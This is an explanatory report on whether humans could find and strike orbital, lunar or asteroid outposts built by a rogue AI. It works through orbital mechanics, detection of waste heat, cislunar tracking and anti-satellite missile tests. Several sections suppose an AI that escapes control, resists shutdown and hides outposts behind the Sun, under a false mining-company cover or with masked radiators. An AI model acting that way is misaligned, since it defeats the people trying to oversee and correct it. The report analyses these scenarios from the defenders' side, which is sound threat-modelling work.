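# Whether humans could strike orbital, lunar or asteroid outposts of a rogue AI

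## The question and the basic physics of orbits

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and resists shutdown. It might try to set up computers, power supplies and factories in orbit, on the Moon or on an asteroid. This report calls any such installation an outpost, from a single satellite to a mining site. People could strike an outpost only if they could find it and reach it with something that does damage before it grew too large or too scattered to deal with. No such outpost exists, so the evidence comes from related fields, including tests of weapons against satellites, spacecraft that have flown into asteroids and the networks that track objects in space. The rest has to come from calculations based on well-established physics.

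### The claim that space is out of reach

Some writers on AI safety hold that nobody on the ground could deal with an AI that had escaped into space. A short forum post, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, makes this argument. Its writer presents it as a quick draft, but it does state the conditions the argument depends on.

The post describes a hypothetical world with several artificial superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, some defending humans and some attacking them. The defensive ones answer to human institutions such as companies, police forces, armies or governments. Those institutions may lack the desire or the mandate to colonise space, so their AIs stay on Earth. An attacking AI has no such restriction. Once in space, it could use the material and energy there to build a weapon that no defender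 on Earth could match. The post's two examples are a laser with a beam wider than the Earth and a space rock, large enough to cause extinction, aimed at the planet.

The conclusion that "offense trumps defense" depends on four conditions. Several superintelligences must exist at once, for instance because nobody had earlier performed a "pivotal act", a decisive step that prevents such a contest. The people who control the defensive ones must fail to colonise space effectively. An attacking one must get off the Earth, and it must be able to turn what it finds into a decisively large weapon. The post generalises that defenders need to mobilise enough resources to beat any weapon that somebody could build from the resources they left alone. It treats this as a reason to pause AI development, to perform a pivotal act, or to align defensive AI with groups that intend to occupy space.

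The weak point is the interval between the last two conditions. An AI that has just left the Earth has no giant laser, only the hardware it launched or seized, and people on the Earth may act while it turns that hardware into industry. A commenter under the post also objected that a thin, very wide structure for focusing a laser would be at least as fragile as a satellite, which tiny pieces of debris can destroy, so a defender might collapse it with a projectile that cost far less. On this view, the Earth has the advantage early on but would lose it later, because a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could gather far more energy than anyone can generate on the ground. The reply to the commenter conceded most of this but suggested that the AI could gather its resources farther away. Neither side gave figures for the distances or the times, and the disagreement depends on both.

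For an outpost to be out of reach, some combination of five assumptions has to hold:

- It is hidden, so that nobody knows where to aim.
- It is distant, so that a weapon needs months or years to arrive.
- It is protected, by rock, by armour or by weapons of its own.
- It is self-sufficient, able to repair and enlarge itself without deliveries from the Earth, so that a blockade would not starve it.
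- It is growing, so that a strike big enough this year is too small the next.

Some of them can conflict. For example, a mining site that doubles its equipment also uses more power and gives off more heat, which makes it easier to see.

### What a strike would be for

How hard the task is depends on what the attacker wants to achieve. An attacker could disable a site, for example by wrecking its solar panels or radiators, but most of the machinery might survive, and an outpost with spare parts and robots might repair the damage. Isolating a site by cutting off its communications and deliveries could shut down an outpost that relies on Earth for replacement chips, but would do much less to a self-sufficient one. To delay an outpost's growth, an attacker would target the equipment needed to make more equipment, such as the power plant, smelter or cargo craft.

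Destroying every site is much harder than destroying one, because it requires a complete list of the sites. The AI could rebuild from a single self-sufficient site missing from the list. A missile test against a satellite is good evidence that a state can wreck one satellite, but almost no evidence that it could destroy an outpost spread over hundreds of places. Copies of the AI on Earth would survive any strike in space.

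### What is off the Earth now

Jonathan McDowell's *Space Statistics* (2026) counted 16,810 active satellites on September 17, 2026, of which 11,114 belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. Counts differ somewhat with the definition of "active". *How Many Satellites Are in Orbit?* (2026), from the tracking site azmth, listed 16,931 in late November and cites a European Space Agency estimate of about 15,800. The active satellites in McDowell's catalogue weigh about 11,300 tonnes in total, roughly as much as one large naval destroyer.

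Very little of that mass does AI work. According to the Atlantic Council's *Space Technology & Innovation*, the startup Starcloud trained the first large language model in space in late 2025, and Axiom Space launched its first dedicated data-centre nodes in January 2026. Some planned projects are much larger. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026) lists nine projects for orbital data centres, which are satellites that carry solar-powered computers. SpaceX proposes a million satellites, Starcloud 88,000, Blue Origin 51,600 and Cowboy Space 20,000, while a Chinese project plans 2,800 and the remaining four plan fewer than a hundred each. As of May 2026, Starcloud had launched one demonstration satellite.

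Eight of the nine projects would use low Earth orbit (LEO), the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. The ninth, a small Japanese system, would use geostationary orbit (GEO), the circle 35,786 km above the equator where a satellite orbits at the same rate as the Earth rotates. Many of the LEO projects favour "dawn-dusk" orbits, which follow the line between day and night and keep the solar panels in almost constant sunlight.

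SpaceX's plan has gone furthest with regulators. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, opened the proposal to public comment in February 2026 with *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reported that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, announced the approval on November 25, 2026. SpaceX must have one satellite of the constellation, called Starmind, in orbit by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, and would fly between 500 and 1,002 km up.

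SpaceX has a licence for a fleet of orbital computing satellites, but Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales notes that the FCC accepted the company's plan for limiting debris only below 600 km, although SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all the satellites higher. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, its goal for orbital computing needs thousands of launches a year. Canales calculates that regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 a year for Starship, the rocket that would carry the satellites. Canales once worked for Viasat, which petitioned against the plan, but the gap between thousands and 145 is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the analysis were considerably biased.

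All of this hardware depends on Earth, where people build and launch it. Shi and Christensen report that the American applicants intend to send most of their data by laser through existing or planned communications networks such as Starlink. SpaceX may also use radio links for command and control, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). Nobody can yet replace a failed chip in orbit. In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, estimates that operators might need about 38% more solar panels, racks and cooling equipment over five years to compensate. It also considers it unlikely that a meaningful share of the world's computing will be in orbit before 2030. That forecast assumes no transformative AI, so it puts no limit on what a superintelligence might do.

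Today's orbital computers look vulnerable when measured against the five assumptions. They are close to Earth, have thin walls, follow catalogued paths, and last only as long as someone on the ground keeps replacing them. An outpost without those weaknesses would have to be very different, and probably somewhere else.

### Speed, height and escape

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways. Gravity pulls it down all the time, but it travels so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. On a circular orbit the pull of gravity, μ/r², exactly supplies the acceleration needed to keep turning, v²/r. Setting the two equal gives the speed:

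v = √(μ/r)

Here r is the distance from the centre of the Earth and μ, the strength of the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². At 550 km above the ground, r is about 6,930 km, so v is 7.6 km/s. One orbit takes about 96 minutes, which is the circumference divided by the speed, 2πr/v. Satellites in higher orbits move more slowly and have farther to travel. In GEO the speed is 3.1 km/s and one orbit takes 23 hours and 56 minutes, the time the Earth takes to turn once.

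Reaching a height is much easier than staying there. Without air resistance, a projectile fired straight up at 3.2 km/s would climb to 550 km before falling back. A satellite needs more than twice that speed to remain at that height. Direct-ascent weapons, missiles that fly from the Earth to a target in space without entering orbit, therefore need less speed than rockets that put satellites into orbit at the same height.

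To leave a body for good, a craft needs escape speed, √(2μ/r), which is about 1.41 times the circular speed at the same distance. For the Earth, escape speed is 11.2 km/s at the surface and 10.7 km/s at an altitude of 550 km. Smaller bodies have much weaker gravity, so escape speed is only 2.4 km/s at the Moon's surface and roughly a quarter of a metre per second, slower than walking pace, on a rocky asteroid 500 metres across. An AI that mined such an asteroid could ship material off it with very little energy.

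### Why an orbit is predictable

A craft with its engine off cannot change its path. Observers can predict where it will be from its position and velocity at one moment and the gravity of the bodies around it, though errors build up as thin air and other small forces act on the craft. An outpost on the Moon or an asteroid moves with its host, whose path astronomers can calculate years ahead.

About 87% of the active satellites in McDowell's catalogue can manoeuvre, which makes their positions harder to predict. If a satellite at 550 km changes its speed by 1 m/s along its path, one orbit later it is about 17 km from where it would otherwise have been (three times the change in speed, multiplied by the orbital period). Unlike a strike on a crater, a strike on a satellite therefore needs fresh tracking data.

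### Delta-v and the rocket equation

Mission planners measure a spacecraft's reach in delta-v, the total change of speed its engines can give it. Distance matters less than one might expect, since a craft coasts between burns without using propellant. A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards, and at the start it must also push all the propellant it will burn later. The rocket equation expresses the cost:

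Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the craft's starting mass, m₁ is its mass when the tanks are empty, and ln is the natural logarithm.

An interceptor waiting in orbit at 550 km must accelerate from 7.6 to 10.7 km/s to escape the Earth, a delta-v of 3.1 km/s. Propellants that keep for years in a tank also have an exhaust speed of about 3.1 km/s, so the logarithm in the rocket equation must equal 1, which makes m₀/m₁ about 2.7. If the interceptor has a mass of 1 tonne when empty, including its tanks and engine, it must start with 1.7 tonnes of propellant. Doubling the delta-v raises this to 6.4 tonnes, and tripling it raises it to 19 tonnes.

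The same calculations apply to an AI moving its equipment, except that machinery bound for an asteroid needs additional delta-v to slow down on arrival. A weapon that does its damage by collision doesn't need to slow down.

### How far away the possible sites are

The formula for circular speed also works for orbits around the Sun, with the Sun's much larger μ in place of the Earth's. The asteroid figures below assume circular orbits, with the near-Earth asteroid at the Earth's distance from the Sun and the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, at 2.1 to 3.3 times that distance.

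| Site | Distance from the Earth | Orbital speed | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEO, 550 km up | 550 km when overhead | 7.6 km/s around the Earth | 0.002 seconds |
| GEO | 35,786 km | 3.1 km/s around the Earth | 0.12 seconds |
| Moon | 384,400 km on average | 1.0 km/s around the Earth | 1.3 seconds |
| Near-Earth asteroid | 7.5 million km on a close pass, 300 million km on the far side of the Sun | 30 km/s around the Sun | 25 seconds to 17 minutes |
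| Main belt | 165 to 640 million km | 16 to 21 km/s around the Sun | 9 to 36 minutes |

Anything launched from the Earth already shares its 30 km/s motion around the Sun, so the engines only have to supply the difference between that and the speeds in the last two rows. The signal delays are harder to overcome. When a main-belt target is at its farthest, a picture from the weapon's camera takes 36 minutes to reach the Earth and a correction takes another 36 to return. At a closing speed of 10 km/s, the weapon covers 43,000 km in those 72 minutes, so it would have to steer itself through the final approach.

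## Finding and tracking an outpost

An attacker needs to know roughly where a target will be, even if the weapon steers itself through the final approach. Before launch, the attacker must detect an object, work out its orbit, identify it, predict where it will be when the weapon arrives, and correct the prediction if the object manoeuvres. Near the Earth this is routine, and the US Department of Defense keeps a comprehensive catalogue of tracked objects. Nobody has an equivalent for the Moon, according to *Protecting cislunar space* (Hedrick, Dailey and Bender, 2025). Cislunar space is the region beyond GEO, out to the Moon and the balance points around it.

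### From a sighting to an aim point

Describing an orbit takes six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. A telescope picture supplies only two, the angles that give the direction to the object, but not its distance. Three pictures taken at different times are in principle enough to calculate an orbit. If they are taken close together in time, the result is unreliable, because a near, slow object and a distant, fast one can trace almost the same short path across the sky.

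Trackers improve a rough orbit by repeated prediction and correction. Clareson, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded State Estimation for Optimization of Cislunar Space Domain Awareness Constellation Design*, use a common method called the extended Kalman filter. A computer moves the estimated position and velocity forward with the equations of motion, and works out how much the uncertainty has grown. When a new measurement arrives, it calculates:

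new estimate = prediction + K × (measured angles − predicted angles)

The factor K is larger when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the measurement. If the object is much farther from its predicted position than the expected error, it has probably manoeuvred, or the tracker has confused two objects.

Identifying a tracked object takes other evidence, such as changes in its brightness. Raub and Krzystyniak, in *XGEO Spacecraft Observation Methods Using Ground-Based Optical Telescopes*, followed the James Webb Space Telescope after its launch and linked changes in its brightness to the unfolding of its sunshield and mirror. In the same way, an observer could notice an outpost spreading large solar panels, but would learn little about its computers.

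### How small errors grow

A satellite in LEO drifts 17 km in one orbit after a 1 m/s change of speed. Extra speed lifts it into a larger orbit that takes longer to complete, so it falls further behind with each orbit. A change δv in the speed v enlarges the orbit by a fraction 2δv/v, and the period, which varies as the size to the power 3/2, grows by a fraction 3δv/v. Over a time t that covers many orbits, the drift adds up to 3 × δv × t.

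An error of 1 cm/s in a satellite's measured speed puts its predicted position off by 2.6 km after a day and 18 km after a week. An engine burn of 1 m/s moves the satellite 260 km from its predicted position in a day, and a burn of 10 m/s moves it 2,600 km. Far from the Earth, the drift over days or weeks is closer to the speed difference multiplied by the time, or 86 km a day for each metre per second.

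Real measurements of distant craft are much less precise than 1 cm/s. When Webb was 1.5 million km away, Raub and Krzystyniak's pictures typically gave its direction to within about 0.005 degrees, or 130 km at that distance. Two such sightings a day apart, with independent errors, would leave its sideways speed uncertain by about 2 m/s and its predicted position a week later uncertain by about 1,300 km. Weeks of observation would greatly reduce that uncertainty. The prediction only has to bring the weapon close enough for its own camera to find the target.

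A spacecraft is harder to track under long, gentle thrust than after a short burn. Willis notes in *To the Moon* that trackers struggle to tell a constant low thrust from the other small forces on a craft. A thrust of 0.1 newtons, the weight of two sheets of office paper, would move a 1-tonne craft in deep space about 370 km from its predicted position in a day and 18,000 km in a week. An outpost built into the Moon or a large asteroid can't change its position this way.

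### What radar and telescopes can see

Radar measures distance directly, which makes it very useful in LEO, but its signal has to spread out twice. The outgoing pulse weakens with the square of the distance, and so does the echo on its way back. The received power is:

P × G × A × σ / ((4π)² × R⁴)

P is the transmitted power, G measures how tightly the antenna focuses the beam, A is the area of the receiving dish, σ is the target's effective reflecting area and R is the distance. An object at the Moon's distance returns an echo about 13,000 times weaker than the same object in GEO, and 22 billion times weaker than at 1,000 km. Larger antennas can make up some of the loss. Willis describes a Chinese project, China Fuyan, that would combine more than 400 dishes, each 25 to 30 metres across, to detect objects 150 million km away. Its first phase has four 16-metre dishes.

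A telescope detects sunlight reflected by the target, so the signal weakens only between the target and the telescope. An object at the Moon's distance looks about 115 times fainter than it would in geostationary orbit under the same lighting. An object in the asteroid belt looks even fainter, because it is farther away and receives less sunlight.

Thornton, Little and colleagues calculated how well a telescope in geosynchronous orbit (GEO) could detect a small spacecraft near the Moon in *Detecting dim targets in cislunar space using GEO/HEO-based optical sensors*. Their target was a sphere with a cross-section of one square metre that reflects 20% of the light falling on it. From 400,000 km away, a 40 cm telescope would collect at most 67 photons a second from the sphere. In the simulation, a one-second exposure gave a signal only 1.5 times the noise. A detection threshold low enough to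 catch all seven simulated targets also produced more than 23,000 false alarms among some 66,000 pixels. A 30-second exposure raised the signal-to-noise ratio to about 8.2 and cut the false alarms to 37.

That result is encouraging, but the simulation assumed that the telescope was already pointed at the right place and that the background stars had been removed. Searching the sky is slower because each picture covers a square only two degrees on a side. Photographing half the sky at 30 seconds a picture would take 43 hours, even if the telescope could turn instantly.

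Raub and Krzystyniak photographed distant spacecraft from the ground, including Webb and the Orion capsule on its way back from the Moon, but they knew where to look because NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory publishes the trajectories. A telescope normally follows a satellite, so the stars smear into streaks and the satellite remains a dot. Distant craft move so slowly across the sky that they look like dots too, as do the stars, so the observers used a technique from asteroid hunting. They lined up successive pictures on the stars and looked for the dot that moved. With Webb, they had to wait at least 20 minutes between pictures.

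### Why cislunar space is harder

According to Willis, extending surveillance from GEO to the Moon means covering ten times the range and 1,000 times the volume. The Moon's glare also swamps sensors pointed near it, in a region that trackers call the "Cone of Shame". Thornton and colleagues assumed that their telescope could not look within 3 degrees of the Moon, which is about 21,000 km at the Moon's distance. They also excluded anything within 20 degrees of the Sun.

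The motion itself is more complicated too. Close to the Earth, a satellite follows something near an ellipse, and standard software treats the Moon's pull as a small correction. In cislunar space that approximation fails. Clareson and colleagues use a simplified model in which the Earth and Moon circle each other and the craft is too light to affect them. In a frame that turns with the two bodies, the equations are:

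ẍ − 2ẏ = ∂U/∂x,  ÿ + 2ẋ = ∂U/∂y,  z̈ = ∂U/∂z

U = ½(x² + y²) + (1 − m)/r₁ + m/r₂

Dots mean rates of change, r₁ and r₂ are the craft's distances from the Earth and Moon in units of the Earth-Moon distance, and m is the Moon's share of their combined mass, 0.012. The terms with 2 and the first term of U come from the frame's rotation, and the other two terms of U come from the gravity of the Earth and Moon. No general formula gives the craft's later position, so a computer has to calculate the path step by step.

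Errors in that path grow exponentially in some places, such as L2, the balance point beyond the far side of the Moon where a craft can keep pace with the Moon. Close to L2, these equations imply that a small error multiplies by about 2.7 every two days, so an uncertainty of 1 km can become 900 km in two weeks. The same instability forces a craft there to keep correcting its course, though some of the looping orbits around L2 are much more stable.

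Avoiding collisions around the Moon currently depends on operators reporting their own spacecraft's positions. Hedrick and colleagues describe a small NASA team that checks for possible collisions using data that missions submit voluntarily. Chinese missions don't submit theirs for lunar orbit, and a rogue AI could also withhold its data.

Existing ground telescopes can help somewhat. The Virginia Tech dissertation *From the Earth to the Moon* (2025) used them to search a sphere at four times the distance of GEO, but only where craft leaving certain cislunar orbits under low thrust would cross it. This cut the search area by 85.3%, though coverage remained partial. Clareson and colleagues found in simulations that well-placed satellites in cislunar space could accurately track targets on several kinds of orbit.

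The US military has started planning such satellites to fill what Aviation Week's *U.S. Space Force Begins Charting Military Presence in Cislunar Space* (2026) calls a "growing surveillance blind spot". Aviation Week's *AFRL Cislunar Space Tracking Prototype Due To Launch In Mid-’27* (2026) reports that a first prototype is due to launch in mid-2027.

### DARPA's TBD2 programme

A more ambitious effort comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, whose *TBD2* aims to track faint objects more than a million kilometres away within hours. The agency's call for proposals, quoted in The Debrief's *DARPA Launches TBD2, the First Deep-Space Surveillance Network to Track Tiny Objects*, sets a goal of tracking objects 1 metre wide at 2 million km, with less than 12 hours between observations. Nobody has yet demonstrated this capability.

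The main sensor would sit about 1.5 million km from the Earth towards the Sun, where it would see the sunlit side of almost everything between the Earth and the Moon. A target 2 million km away is 25 times fainter than the one Thornton and colleagues simulated at 400,000 km, and DARPA limits the telescope to half a metre across, so the target would be invisible in any single picture. The programme would instead use track-before-detect, which involves adding up the light along many possible paths over a series of pictures and checking whether the total for any path rises above the noise.

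Checking the many possible paths takes a lot of computation. DARPA estimates that current algorithms need about 300 trillion calculations a second. According to The Debrief, specialised spacecraft boards can perform 75 to 150 billion, and common radiation-hardened processors fewer than 4 billion. Better algorithms would have to close most of that gap while finding more than 95% of targets and keeping the false-alarm rate below 1%.

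The DARPA programme should deliver prototype algorithms and designs for the sensors after 15 months, but someone would still have to build and launch the sensors. A single sensor would leave blind spots, including the space behind the Moon, so DARPA envisages others closer in.

### Waste heat

Telescopes that detect heat offer another way to find an outpost. Almost all the power a computer or factory uses ends up as heat, and in a vacuum the only lasting way to lose it is to radiate it. At 300 K, about room temperature, a perfect radiator gives off 459 watts per square metre, so a 1 MW outpost needs about 2,200 square metres of radiating surface and a 1 GW outpost needs 2.2 square kilometres.

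NASA's planned NEO Surveyor, a 50 cm infrared telescope that will search for near-Earth asteroids, is a useful comparison. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023) gives its required detection limit as 110 to 280 microjansky at wavelengths of 6 to 10 micrometres, depending on the background glow in that part of the sky. A microjansky is 10⁻³² watts per square metre per hertz. The paper gives an expected launch date of September 2027. NASA reported in October 2026 that the sunshade was ready and spacecraft development was continuing.

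If the outpost radiates evenly in all directions, its heat spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is its distance from the telescope. At 1 astronomical unit (150 million km, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), that area is 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, so an outpost emitting 1 MW delivers 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts to each square metre at the telescope. By the standard formula for thermal radiation, a 300 K object emits a fraction of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its heat per hertz at 8 micrometres, the middle of the band. Multiplying the two gives a signal of 4.7 microjansky. The signal is proportional to the power, so 1 GW gives 4,700 microjansky.

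| Outpost | Signal from 1 astronomical unit | Compared with NEO Surveyor's limit | Greatest distance for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 4.7 microjansky | 23 to 59 times too faint | 19 to 31 million km |
| 1 GW | 4,700 microjansky | 17 to 43 times brighter than necessary | 610 to 980 million km |

The survey would miss the smaller outpost at 1 astronomical unit. The telescope can stare at one spot for up to 20 times longer than usual, but this would lower the detection limit by a factor of only about 4.5, which isn't enough to detect the outpost. The larger outpost would be easy to detect, even across much of the asteroid belt. The smallest outpost the survey could detect at 1 astronomical unit would use somewhere between about 23 and 60 MW, as much power as a single large data centre.

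Recognising the outpost is harder than detecting it, because asteroids also give off heat. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a dark asteroid 140 metres across absorbs about 20 MW of sunlight and re-emits it as heat, and one 1 km across emits about 1 GW. A new 1 GW source near the Earth's orbit would attract attention, since Mainzer and colleagues report that astronomers had probably found more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across by 2011. But a 1 GW outpost on a known asteroid 5 km across would raise the total heat by only about 4%, which is less than the 7% error allowed in the telescope's brightness measurements.

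The AI could also try to reduce the signal by running its radiators at 200 K. This would cut the signal to a quarter but require five times the radiator area, and a 1 GW site would still be above the limit. Pointing the radiators away from the Earth would work better against a single telescope, but not against several spread around the Sun. Solar power makes concealment harder, because panels that turn 30% of sunlight into electricity must shed most of the rest as heat. An outpost that needs 1 GW of electricity from them would give off about 3.3 GW in all.

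### Places to hide

The far side of the Moon never faces the Earth, so telescopes on Earth can't see an outpost there. A satellite in polar orbit around the Moon can, because the Moon turns beneath it and brings every longitude under its path twice a month. At night, when the ground may cool to 100 K, a square kilometre of it emits about 6 MW, and a 1 MW site would show up on a good infrared camera as a warm spot. The site would be much harder to detect in the midday heat, and even harder if it were buried, though it would still have to release its heat somewhere.

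An outpost would have more room to hide behind the Sun. NEO Surveyor will not look within 45 degrees of the Sun, so half of Earth's orbit will always be out of its sight. An outpost that took exactly a year to orbit the Sun could stay in the hidden half indefinitely. It would drift out within about seven years if its orbit were 5% larger. A telescope elsewhere around the Sun could search the hidden half, but Mainzer and colleagues warn that it would send data home several orders of magnitude more slowly.

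Small, dark objects are hard to find. Some asteroids reflect only about 3% of visible light, which is one reason surveys had found perhaps 40% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres by 2023. NEO Surveyor should add 200,000 to 300,000 new objects, some only 10 metres across, but this will take years. It will return to each patch of sky about every two weeks, according to *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023). That is often enough to track an asteroid, but it may not be often enough to track a craft that keeps changing course.

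An outpost might also operate openly under a false description. One writer on space governance argues that somebody building a vast swarm of solar collectors could pass for an asteroid-mining company for years. The collectors could stay near the asteroid, where the company would say they powered the mine. They might be only millimetres thick and almost invisible from Earth when edge-on. The writer is only about 20% sure that anyone could manage this and doubts the deception would last long, but thinks a short head start might be enough because the swarm would grow so quickly.

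Turning a solar collector edge-on to the Earth is of limited use for hiding it. A collector that faces the Sun from the asteroid belt presents at least 88% of its area to the Earth, because from there the Earth and Sun always lie in roughly the same direction. If it turned edge-on to the Earth, it would lose more than half its power. Nearer the Earth's orbit, a collector can face the Sun while staying edge-on to the Earth, but only part of the time.

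A second objection is that so much activity leaves traces. The launches are hard to hide. A critic of the argument also pointed out that nobody yet has most of the necessary technology, so developing it would take a conspicuous effort larger than the Apollo programme. Radio transmissions can also give a spacecraft away. Willis reports that amateurs used them to follow China's Chang'e 5 as it moved to a distant orbit around the Moon. Hedrick and colleagues note that when the satellite Intelsat 33e broke up in 2024, a commercial radio network detected the loss of its signal nearly 20 minutes before the US military confirmed the break-up with telescopes.

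These traces are strongest at the beginning. A superintelligence might do the development work faster and with fewer people, an outpost that makes its own parts needs few launches, and narrow laser beams can replace radio. But the outpost still gives off waste heat, which increases as it grows. This heat could expose a false description of a known site. For example, a mine that declared 50 MW of machinery but gave off 1 GW would need an explanation. Posing as a legitimate mining business protects an outpost by making governments hesitate to attack, which gives it time to grow while they investigate. The disguise doesn't hide the outpost, because a mining company's location is public.

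## Striking targets in Earth orbit

Several countries can already destroy a satellite if it flies low enough and trackers know its orbit. One way is a direct-ascent missile, launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft. The other is a co-orbital weapon, which goes into orbit first, perhaps years in advance, and later approaches the target or fires at it. Direct-ascent missiles have the better test record, but satellites that could serve as co-orbital weapons already operate at altitudes where no missile has hit a target.

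### From launch to collision

In a direct-ascent attack, radars measure the satellite's orbit, and a computer picks a point on it that the missile and the satellite can reach at the same moment. The rocket burns for a few minutes at most, then drops away and leaves a kill vehicle, a small craft with a sensor and thrusters, to coast upwards. The kill vehicle then tracks the target with its own equipment and adjusts its path until the two collide, according to *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) by the Secure World Foundation, a private body that promotes the peaceful use of space.

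A missile doesn't need to reach orbital speed to strike a satellite, because the satellite's own motion provides the impact speed. At 850 km, a satellite moves at 7.4 km/s. The missile's kill vehicle is almost stationary near the top of its climb, so the two collide at about that speed. The collision releases roughly 27 megajoules per kilogram of kill vehicle, more than six times the energy of the same mass of TNT.

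Hitting a satellite is harder than reaching its altitude. At 7.4 km/s, a timing error of a thousandth of a second means a miss of about 7 metres. If a kill vehicle is on course to miss by 1 km and its sensor detects the satellite a minute before the planned collision, when the two are about 440 km apart, it must add 17 m/s of sideways speed to hit. With only ten seconds left, it would need 100 m/s. The interceptor on the American ASM-135 missile carried 63 small rocket motors for such corrections.

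Early missiles weren't this accurate. In 1959 the American Bold Orion missile passed 6.4 km from its target, and the missiles the US kept ready in the 1960s relied on a nuclear warhead that could probably disable a satellite from 8 km away.

Modern kill vehicles usually home in on heat. The sensors on America's ground-based interceptors use two infrared bands suited to detecting warheads at about room temperature. Whether they could home in on a particular satellite depends on its temperature, its surface and whether it is in sunlight, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025). An orbital data centre would probably be an easy target for such a sensor, because it needs large radiators at roughly room temperature.

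### The record of tests

Four countries have destroyed satellites with direct-ascent missiles, in each case their own.

| Date | Country | Missile | Target | Altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 13, 1985 | United States | ASM-135, from an F-15 fighter | Solwind P78-1 | 555 km |
| January 11, 2007 | China | SC-19, from the ground | FengYun-1C | 865 km |
| February 20, 2008 | United States | SM-3 Block IA, from a cruiser | USA-193 | 240 km |
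| March 27, 2019 | India | PDV Mk II, from the ground | Microsat-R | About 300 km |
| November 15, 2021 | Russia | Nudol, from the ground | Cosmos 1408 | About 480 km |

These tests are good evidence that a state can hit a satellite in a known orbit a few hundred kilometres up, but weaker evidence that it could hit a target that resists. None of the five satellites manoeuvred to avoid being hit, and Panda (2021), in *The Dangerous Fallout of Russia’s Anti-Satellite Missile Test*, notes that the Russian one was already defunct. The Americans also modified the software of three missiles for the 2008 shot. All these collisions created debris, some of which is still in orbit.

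Outsiders can't work out a reliable hit rate for anti-satellite missiles, because the tests are few and governments often keep their aims secret. China has carried out more than a dozen tests since 2005, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). In a 2006 test, the interceptor passed near a satellite without striking it, and nobody outside China knows whether it was supposed to hit. The Space Review's *The successful development of Russia’s counterspace activities in LEO and GEO* reports around ten Nudol tests, with mixed results.

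### How high a missile can reach

A missile coasting upwards trades speed for height. If it starts at the ground, flies straight up and meets no air, the speed it needs to reach a distance r from the centre of the Earth is:

v = √(2μ × (1/R − 1/r))

R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and μ is the strength of its gravity, as before. For a target at 850 km, r is 7,221 km, v is 3.8 km/s, and the climb takes about eight minutes. For GEO, v is 10.3 km/s and the climb takes about four hours. For the Moon's distance, v is 11.1 km/s.

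The table compares these speeds with the Secure World Foundation's estimates for American missile-defence interceptors, which could also attack satellites. The Foundation's heights for the SM-3 are slightly greater than those the formula gives, probably because the engines burn out well above the ground.

| Missile or destination | Speed when the engines stop | Greatest height |
|---|---|---|
| SM-3 Block IA | 3.0 km/s | 600 km |
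| SM-3 Block IIA | 4.5 to 5.5 km/s | 1,450 to 2,350 km |
| Ground-based interceptor | 7 to 8 km/s | About 6,000 km |
| Needed for GEO | 10.3 km/s | 35,786 km |
| Needed for the Moon's distance | 11.1 km/s | 378,000 km |

The newer SM-3 could therefore reach most or all of LEO, including every height planned for SpaceX's Starmind satellites. The Space Review gives Nudol a reach of 850 km, and the Secure World Foundation estimates 1,000 to 1,500 km for China's SC-19. No American interceptor comes close to GEO. A missile also can't reach as high if it has to fly sideways to meet its target, although ships can avoid much of this loss by sailing under the satellite's path.

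Most of the effort of climbing out of the Earth's gravity goes into the first part. Going from 850 km to GEO takes another 6.5 km/s, while going on to the Moon, more than ten times as far away, takes only 0.8 km/s more. By the rocket equation, with an exhaust speed of 3.1 km/s, reaching GEO multiplies the starting mass needed for the same final mass by eight, and continuing to the Moon adds only about 29%. A missile that can reach GEO can therefore almost reach the Moon, and a lighter kill vehicle might make up the difference.

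The kill vehicle would need more changes than the rocket. It would have to keep its power, radio and sensor working for days and correct its course along the way. Even the four-hour flight to GEO gives a target time to move. If a satellite there changed its speed by 1 m/s when the missile launched, it would be about 15 km from its predicted position when the missile arrived.

### China's 2013 launch

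Nobody is publicly known to have hit a satellite above 865 km with a direct-ascent missile. The main evidence that China could do so is a launch on May 13, 2013. The Chinese Academy of Sciences described it as a scientific experiment that released barium powder more than 10,000 km up. US Strategic Command said the rocket appeared to be on a ballistic path "nearly to geosynchronous Earth orbit". The Secure World Foundation finds the American account more convincing. A satellite photograph taken the month before shows what looks like a mobile missile launcher at the launch site, and the rocket's re-entry over the Indian Ocean fits a path that peaked at about 30,000 km.

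A vertical shot to 30,000 km needs 10.2 km/s, only about 0.15 km/s less than one to GEO. If the foundation is right about the path, China had a rocket nearly powerful enough to reach GEO 13 years ago. But the launch had no known target, so it is no evidence that China can guide a kill vehicle into a satellite at that height.

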